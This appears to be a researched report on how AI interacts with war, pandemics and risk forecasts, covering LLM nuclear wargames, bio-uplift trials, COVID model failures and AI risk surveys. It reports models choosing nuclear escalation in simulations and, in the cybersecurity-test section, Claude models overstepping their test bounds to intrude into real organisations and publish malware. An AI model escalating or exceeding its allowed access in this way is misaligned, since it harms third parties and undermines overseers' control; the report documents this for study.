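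| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear actions.

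GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. In one such game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

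### Why the rates are so high

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Both sides lost some of their forces when they fought, but the models had no populations to protect and no future beyond the game.

The simulation also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. This is a fair way to represent confusion in war, but the accidents could only make actions more severe. Both all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 resulted from this rule, after the model had chosen something less extreme. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war.

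No one seems to have published a direct replication of the tournament. The closest later work, by Jensen and colleagues, used a very different method. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and chose to use them in less than 2%.

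Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. The highest rate of nuclear use Jensen and colleagues found for any model was 1.9% of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.981¹⁶). That is still far below the 64% to 86% in Payne's table. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the different models and the way each side responded to the other.

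The answers were also unstable. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

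The language a model is run in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a final move in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

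### From simulated leaders to real ones

These experiments are poor evidence of how often a real government would use nuclear weapons. Real leaders have advisers, allies, voters and families, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Payne also suggests that the human record may be too short to show how people would behave under enough pressure. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tasks, so there are no human results to compare with the models'.

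Models also behave differently when asked to forecast a crisis than when asked to win one. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) questioned several models about the Iran war as it unfolded. They tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely but nuclear threats as plausible. But some too readily predicted that Iran would formally withdraw from its commitments on nuclear weapons. An AI adviser that overestimates how far an enemy will go could push a leader towards a pre-emptive step.

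The experiments are more useful as a warning about relying on a model's advice. An official who asks a model once may get a confident recommendation, when another run of the same model would produce a conflicting one. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but an official in a hurry may not do that.

### When a test intrusion looks like an attack

AI could also start a crisis by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up left them connected. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

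Anthropic concluded that the models acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It found no attempt to hide the intrusions, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

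None of these intrusions caused an international crisis, and what follows is inference. If a government found an American AI model inside its power grid during a confrontation with the United States, it would have to consider whether the intrusion was a test that went wrong, a crime or preparation for an attack. Criminals and spies use AI too. In 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. So the government would have no reason to assume that the intrusion was an accident.

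The developer might not be able to reassure anyone in time. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If the victim's government had asked about it in February, an honest denial from the company would have been wrong, and the later correction might have made the denial look like a cover-up.

Governments often investigate a cyberattack for weeks before blaming anyone and rarely respond with military force, which makes this danger smaller. The risk would be highest if an intrusion reached a warning system or a military network and the victim thought an attack was imminent. Isolating test systems from the internet would prevent most accidents of this kind, however the model behaved.

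In the assessment, the models kept treating the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. Armies train their systems in exercises, so a military AI with the same fault might mistake a real crisis for another exercise, though nobody has reported such a case.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Some researchers think that threats against AI systems could make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centres if those failed.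 Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to respond this way.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already close to this position, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to defend. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger sabotage, keeping data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what happens inside them.

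Whether the threat deters anyone depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from winning the race, *L* what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged the project, and *s* the chance that they notice in time and stop it. If holding back costs nothing, the threat works only when

*s* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance that rivals stop the project, *s*, has to be above 91% for the threat to deter it. Rivals with a 90% chance of noticing the project and a 90% chance of stopping it once they notice would succeed only 81% of the time. A state that expects its rivals to race anyway would also lose by holding back, so the threat would have to be even more reliable.

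That is a serious problem because progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Rivals can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but an important new algorithm may leave no sign they can detect. Sabotage may also achieve less than the attacker hopes. Computers can survive a strike, as Yandex's supercomputers reportedly did, and a state that has copied its model's weights to several places could resume work elsewhere.

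The threat is more effective if leaders fear that sabotage would lead to war, since that makes *L* much larger. But the same fear makes rivals reluctant to carry out the threat, and any resulting war would be terrible. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centre in peacetime would also be far riskier than the wartime strikes of 2026.

States might also respond by hiding their projects or rushing to finish before anyone could intervene, and both would leave less time for safety testing. Another danger is that a government expecting sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary outage.

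Supporters can reply that when states are tempted to attack each other's AI projects, a rule both sides understand is safer than no rule. That is probably right if the alternative is unannounced sabotage. But the conditions that would make the proposal stable, especially verification, would also make it much easier to negotiate ordinary limits on AI. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a warning that such attacks may happen than as a plan for keeping the peace.

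### How AI could make a crisis safer

The simplest benefit would be fewer false alarms. In the invented example above, cutting the false alarm rate from one day in 1,000 to one day in 10,000 would remove nine out of ten chances for a mistaken launch. Leaders would be more likely to believe the remaining alarms, so they would still need a second source of evidence that does not rely on the same satellites or software.

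Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between continents. If AI cut the time to check a warning from ten minutes to three, a leader would have seven more minutes to think or telephone the other side. The danger the Federation describes arises when armies use the saved time to respond sooner. Governments could prevent this by keeping the old deadline or by restricting the AI to one task, such as flagging warnings for another check when the evidence looks weak.

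AI could also help with arms control by comparing thousands of satellite images to check that a country has no more launchers than it declared. But the same tools could help an attacker find the launchers. Inspectors could reduce that risk by reporting totals without locations, or by working from images old enough that mobile launchers have moved.

Better communication may be the easiest improvement. Rival governments could use their existing crisis hotlines to report that an AI system had entered a foreign network by mistake. Such a message would calm a crisis only if it arrived before the victim responded, so developers would have to detect such intrusions within hours instead of months.

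## The COVID-19 pandemic and future pandemics

A pandemic changes how people live, so an AI model may keep producing answers that no longer fit the world. The computers keep running, whereas wars and storms can stop them by damaging buildings or cutting off power. COVID-19 disrupted models in this way in many countries at once, and it is the best-documented case of a global shock to AI in everyday use. Researchers have also tested whether AI could help someone start an outbreak, but only in experiments.

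### When past data stopped resembling the present

Many shops use machine learning to predict their sales. A model trained on several years of records can learn how demand for flour depends on the season, the price and the previous week's sales. In March 2020 shoppers began stocking up and baking at home. Few models had been trained on data like this, a problem known as distribution shift, so a shop that trusted its model would have ordered far too little flour. If it then retrained the model on that spring's sales, the same problem might have led it to order far too much once people's cupboards were full.

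Distribution shift can also be hard to notice. Suppose a bank's model flags payments to online shops that a customer has never used before, which catches half of all frauds but also flags 1% of honest payments. If 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, the model catches 500 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 21 is real. In a lockdown, people who used to shop in town start buying online, and 5% of honest payments now go to online shops that are new to the customer. The model then raises about 50,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 101 is real. A bank that tracked only the share of frauds caught would miss the problem, because that share is still half.

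Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, distinguish two kinds of shift, both of which the pandemic caused. In data drift, the inputs change, as when far more payments are made online. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different. For example, when lenders let borrowers postpone mortgage payments, a record without missed payments became weaker evidence that the borrower could afford the loan.

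In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about the pandemic's effect on their machine learning models. Its *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) covers 26 banks, which held around 88% of all UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. The survey did not measure how much worse, or whether the banks lost money as a result. Older statistical models also needed recalibrating, so the problem was not unique to AI.

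Half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important. Around 35% became more willing to take risks with it, although only 16% increased funding or staff for existing systems. The banks had good reason to be enthusiastic, since some used machine learning to process a surge in applications for government-backed loans.

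### Medical AI built in a hurry

Researchers also built hundreds of new models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed the earliest of these in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) and updated the review for two years. Another team reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans.

| Review | What it assessed | Verdict |
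|---|---|---|
| Wynants and colleagues, studies up to April 2020 | 66 models | None recommended for use |
| Final version, accepted July 2022 | 606 models that predict illness or its course | 29 at low risk of bias, 32 unclear, 545 at high risk |
| *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2020) | 61 studies of scans, selected from 2,212 | None of potential clinical use |

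Many of the models had excellent reported accuracy. Some diagnostic models scored above 0.99 on the C index, a common measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. But the tests behind such scores were often poor. One team built a model to identify severe illness in children using 105 patients, only eight of whom were severely ill, then tested it on the same children and reported a perfect score. A model can get that score by memorising the patients, a fault called overfitting.

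Another team tested its model on scans of infected patients from China and uninfected people from the United States. The model scored 0.996, but it could have done well just by learning to tell the two countries' scans apart.

Some studies left out patients whose outcome was still unknown. Suppose 100 people enter hospital and, when the study ends, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still there. Leaving out those 50 gives a death rate of 20%. If five of them die later, the true rate is 15%. A model trained on the incomplete data will therefore tend to overestimate the risk of death.

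The final version of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* found that the most common fault in the studies it reviewed was having too few patients. It rated 29 models at low risk of bias, up from none earlier, but that rating means only that the research methods were sound. A hospital would still need to check that a model worked on its own patients.

The reviews are strong evidence that most of these tools were not fit for use. They are weaker evidence about whether the tools harmed patients, because they assessed published studies and did not count patients who received worse treatment. They also did not compare the models with medical AI built in normal times, so it is unclear how many of the flaws haste caused. Scarce data probably also contributed, since nobody had thousands of well-documented cases in the first weeks of a new disease.

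### Would today's AI cope better?

The models that failed in 2020 mostly did one narrow task using patterns in past data. A current language model can read the day's health guidance and take a new lockdown into account without retraining, which should make it better at handling some sudden changes if someone gives it the right information. But banks and shops still have good reasons to use narrow models for fraud detection and sales forecasting, because they need huge numbers of predictions quickly and cheaply.

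No shock as broad as COVID-19 has yet tested the current generation of AI, so the evidence is indirect. In AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory described in *Nature* in 2026, AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still had to prepare materials and step in when some equipment failed.

Current models can also misjudge what is new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation had a similar problem. Such errors would matter in the first weeks of an outbreak, when doctors need to know which features of the disease are really unusual.

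### Can AI help someone cause an outbreak?

Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives people "uplift", and usually measure it against what people can do with an ordinary internet search. In the largest published laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the best large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

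Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

Other measures suggest a small benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them substantially.

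Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong advice from the models was another cause of this result, which some people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about them. The trial had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

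Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, although people who received good advice could still fail in the lab. The original result is now weak evidence about current models.

AI makes a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which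 suggests that people could learn to use the models more effectively.

The two studies are consistent, because answering biology questions is only part of what an attacker would have to do. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner examines the gap between such test scores and an estimate of real-world risk. None of these trials measures how many people would want to cause an outbreak, whether they could get the materials, or whether someone would stop them.

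There is less evidence on the newest models. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another trial, which compared Reflection's model with a rival's to see whether releasing Reflection's would add to the danger. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should be more informative.

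Claims that AI has already designed new viruses also call for some caution. In 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers used an AI model to generate working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, objects that the researchers had trained the model on close relatives of the virus they asked for, so its designs were more like variations on known viruses than inventions. If that is right, the study is little evidence of whether AI could design a new human disease.

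An outbreak could also start by accident. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Even if each experiment became slightly safer, a large enough increase in the number of experiments would cause more accidents. The forecast is reasonable, but GovAI does not claim that AI has already caused such an accident.

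### Safeguards and what they cost

Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the models it released in September could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that they could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

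Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold, but complains that the company does not make clear what result would cross it. He also doubts that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a model that crossed it.

Developers use several layers of protection. A model can refuse a dangerous request, and separate software called a classifier can block the conversation. The non-profit SecureBio tested both layers before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when the classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have made up for the early model's failure to refuse.

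Safeguards also block honest researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Researchers who need fewer restrictions can apply for the Mythos version of the same model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

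A pandemic would make this trade-off much harder. Thousands of scientists would suddenly have urgent questions about a virus, and AI companies would be under pressure to relax the blocks that protect against misuse. Approving researchers in advance would reduce that pressure, but it would not address open-weight models, which users can run without the developer's classifiers.

### How AI can help against a pandemic

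The best evidence that AI helped patients in the last pandemic is the case of baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In February 2020, scientists at the British company BenevolentAI picked it out after using AI to search medical research for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The AI narrowed the search, but it took a large trial to show that the drug worked. In RECOVERY, a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not.

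AI was less decisive in detecting the outbreak. On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports and other data, warned its clients about the cases in Wuhan. ProMED, a warning service run by human experts, had published an alert the day before. Many governments took weeks to act, so a few more days' notice might not have changed much.

Designing a vaccine faster would also have saved little time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and its government partners had settled on a vaccine design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design therefore took about two of the 342 days between the sequence's publication and the vaccine's authorisation, and most of the rest went on testing and manufacturing. AI could save more time by helping scientists prepare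 vaccines before an outbreak or run trials more efficiently.

In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The same month, OpenAI offered eligible universities sponsored access to a model built for the life sciences, as described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. It is too early to tell whether either will make the next pandemic less deadly.

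### Measured effects and forecasts

COVID-19 showed two of the ways a pandemic can make AI fail. It made some banks' models less accurate, and most of the medical models that researchers built during the emergency were unreliable. Both are AI service failures, and the review and survey that reported them did not link either to a large loss of life.

AI-assisted outbreaks and AI misuse during outbreaks both remain forecasts. Controlled trials have tested some of the steps towards causing an outbreak. AI helped people a lot with computer tasks but gave little clear help in the laboratory, though the laboratory result comes from models more than a year old. During an outbreak, criminals could use AI to sell fake cures or forge health advice while people are frightened and officials are busy. It would be surprising if nobody tried, but the studies above do not measure how much harm this would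 add.

A severe pandemic could also weaken the supervision of AI for much longer than a storm would. AI systems could keep running for months while many of their engineers were ill or caring for their families. COVID-19 had no documented effect of this kind, partly because engineers could work from home. In a deadlier pandemic, an AI company might have to choose between running a useful service with less supervision and shutting it down, as it might after an uneven blackout. It might also be tempted to let AI agents do the missing engineers' work.

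## What published AI risk estimates assume about other catastrophes

If a war or a deadly pandemic could change how carefully people supervise AI, an estimate of AI risk depends on which other disasters the forecaster took into account. A conditional estimate gives the probability if some other event does or does not happen, while an unconditional estimate averages over both possibilities. Most well-known AI risk figures look unconditional, but few come with any mention of wars or pandemics. The clearest condition is attached to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive rather than to estimates of how dangerous it will be.

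Most studies of the largest risks treat threats separately, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Their own review generally assumes "business as usual", meaning that people continue to reduce risks about as much as they did at the time of the estimate. They suspect that this overstates future risk, because people may find better ways to prevent disasters. If a war drew governments' attention away from AI safety, the assumption would instead understate the risk.

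### The largest survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

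In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom used almost the same wording as this survey for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040.

Grace and colleagues left the instruction out of a similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation. The 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for the question with the instruction. Some respondents might have allowed for wars and collapses, and Grace and colleagues mention the missing instruction as one possible explanation for the gap. It is unlikely to be the main one, because respondents would have to think such disruption extremely likely. They had also just thought about when AI could replace surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem further away.

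The extinction questions have no such instruction either. Each respondent saw one of three versions, all concerning human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* prints all three in full.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
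| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Some respondents could have allowed for a war that made AI companies careless while others assumed a peaceful century, and the published answers do not show who did which. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as AI "causing" extinction. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, some would blame AI and others would blame the weapons.

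The medians also show how much wording matters. The median for losing control of AI was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. If wording alone can double the median, a comparison between surveys could easily miss a substantial effect of war.

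The 5% figure is fairly robust in other respects. People alarmed about AI may have been more likely to take part, but Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

The extinction question came at the end of the survey, after many respondents had read the instruction to assume no major disruption, and some may have kept it in mind. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the timing questions and have published the anonymised data, so another researcher could check whether people who had read the instruction gave different answers about extinction. The comparison would be imperfect because the two timing questions also differ in other ways.

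Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how good or bad HLMI would be in the long run, this time on the assumption that it "will at some point exist". The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. This assumption excludes futures in which a nuclear war stops anyone from ever building HLMI, but includes those in which people build it after the war, perhaps in a hurry. Accounting for the excluded futures lowers the estimate only slightly. If there is a 10% chance that something prevents HLMI for good, a 5% risk given HLMI becomes 4.5% overall.

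### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on the largest risks from June to October 2022. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and finally debated them in mixed groups. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

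The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts for all causes combined, and readers' comments add some of the figures for individual causes. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
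| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

AI experts gave the 3% estimate for AI. According to Grace and colleagues, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2%, and people who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%.

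The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction from any cause. The experts' medians for AI and nuclear war add up to 3.55%, compared with their 6% estimate for any cause. The remainder in each case is not necessarily the risk from disasters that combine.

That conclusion would be wrong, because medians need not add up, even when each forecaster's own numbers do and the risks don't interact. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk of extinction at 3%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to a pandemic. The median for each cause is zero, but the median for the total is 3%. The medians can also add up to more than the total. If each forecaster divides a total of 4% equally between two of these causes, and each leaves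 out a different one, the median for every cause is 2% and the medians add up to 6%.

The median forecasts for individual causes come closer to adding up to the median forecast for total risk when the same people are pessimistic about every cause. If the forecasters ranked in the same order for every cause, and the list of causes was complete, the medians would add up exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts were highly correlated across topics, so at least part of the gap between the sum and the total is probably there because the list leaves out causes such as natural disasters and technologies that nobody has invented yet.

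People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Some people were therefore more pessimistic than others in general, but the correlation doesn't show whether any of them thought an AI disaster would make nuclear war more likely.

Each person's own forecasts for a complete list of causes would be more informative. But those forecasts would add up to more than the person's total if they counted a nuclear war started by AI under both AI and nuclear war, and to less if they counted it under neither. Either mismatch might reflect how the person sorted disasters into categories rather than what they believed about how the risks interact.

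The tournament's results so far do not show whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth about AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later check by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes the panel's results published in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A war over Taiwan could prevent that by cutting the supply of chips, but the review reports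 the forecast without any condition about such events.

### Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates

Some of the most cited figures are one person's judgement, which at least avoids the problem with medians. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. It also reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 points from AI.

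Ord's estimates for individual risks, most of which appeared above in McAleese's calculation, add up to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe would be about 18%, because some futures would contain more than one. Ord's total is lower, at one in six (16.7%). This could be because the catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures, since a future with two of them counts only once. But Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so a gap of one or two points is no evidence of how much interaction the estimate assumes.

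Ord's estimates allow for the possibility that humanity starts to take these risks much more seriously, and Ord says they would otherwise be substantially higher. A reader who discounted them further for future safety work would therefore count that work twice.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. It gives a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and pursue goals, and an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. It gives a 40% chance that making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of them will seek power in ways that do enormous damage. It then gives a 40% chance that this will permanently disempower nearly all of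 humanity, and a 95% chance that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

None of Carlsmith's six steps mentions a war or a pandemic, but either could affect several of them. A chip shortage could make the AI systems harder to build by 2070, while a war would strengthen the incentive to use them and might make a failure harder to correct. The final figure may already include such effects, to the extent that Carlsmith considered them, but nobody can separate them from the published numbers.

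### Models based on computing power

Several influential forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive rely on trends in compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as the human brain might require. Its original median was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on compute and algorithms move the central estimates to around 2030.

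The inputs to these forecasting models include the cost of hardware, the efficiency of training and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, but not blockades or blackouts. Someone using such a model could represent a chip shortage by lowering the growth of compute for a few years. Otherwise, the forecast effectively assumes that the trend continues. The models also predict dates, so they could not capture the effect of a war on how carefully a company tests its systems.

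### Why it matters how the question excludes catastrophes

Scott Garrabrant's *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018) explains why asking forecasters to suppose that nothing else goes wrong may cause problems.

Garrabrant imagines a forecaster, Alice. If nuclear war were impossible, she would expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, to arrive at a random time in the next 100 years. If AGI were impossible, she would expect an extinction-level nuclear war at a random time in the same period. The two dates are independent, but whichever event comes first prevents the other.

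Ignoring war, Alice's median date for AGI is 50 years from now. Suppose that someone instead asks for the date on the condition that no nuclear war happens first. If AGI is due in year 10, it has a 90% chance of arriving before the war, but if it is due in year 90, it has only a 10% chance. The condition therefore removes most of the futures in which AGI comes late. Given that AGI comes first, the chance that it has arrived by year *t* is

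1 − (1 − *t*/100)².

This reaches one half after about 29 years. Garrabrant's post says 33 years, which is the mean of the distribution and not its median.

Alice's answer would change again if the question covered every future, including those in which the war comes first and AGI never arrives.

| What Alice is asked to do | Chance of AGI within 50 years | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore nuclear war | 50% | 50 years |
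| Consider only futures in which AGI comes first | 75% | 29 years |
| Count all futures | 37.5% | 100 years |

Garrabrant thinks most people who hear the conditional question mentally replace it with the one about ignoring war, and that the second question is more useful to discuss. To make that question precise, Garrabrant suggests a procedure in which Alice imagines a random future. If it ends in nuclear war in year 40, she replaces it with another in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year 40, and she repeats this until she reaches a future with AGI. Alice's median is then 50 years again, because she continues the futures that war cut short instead of discarding them.

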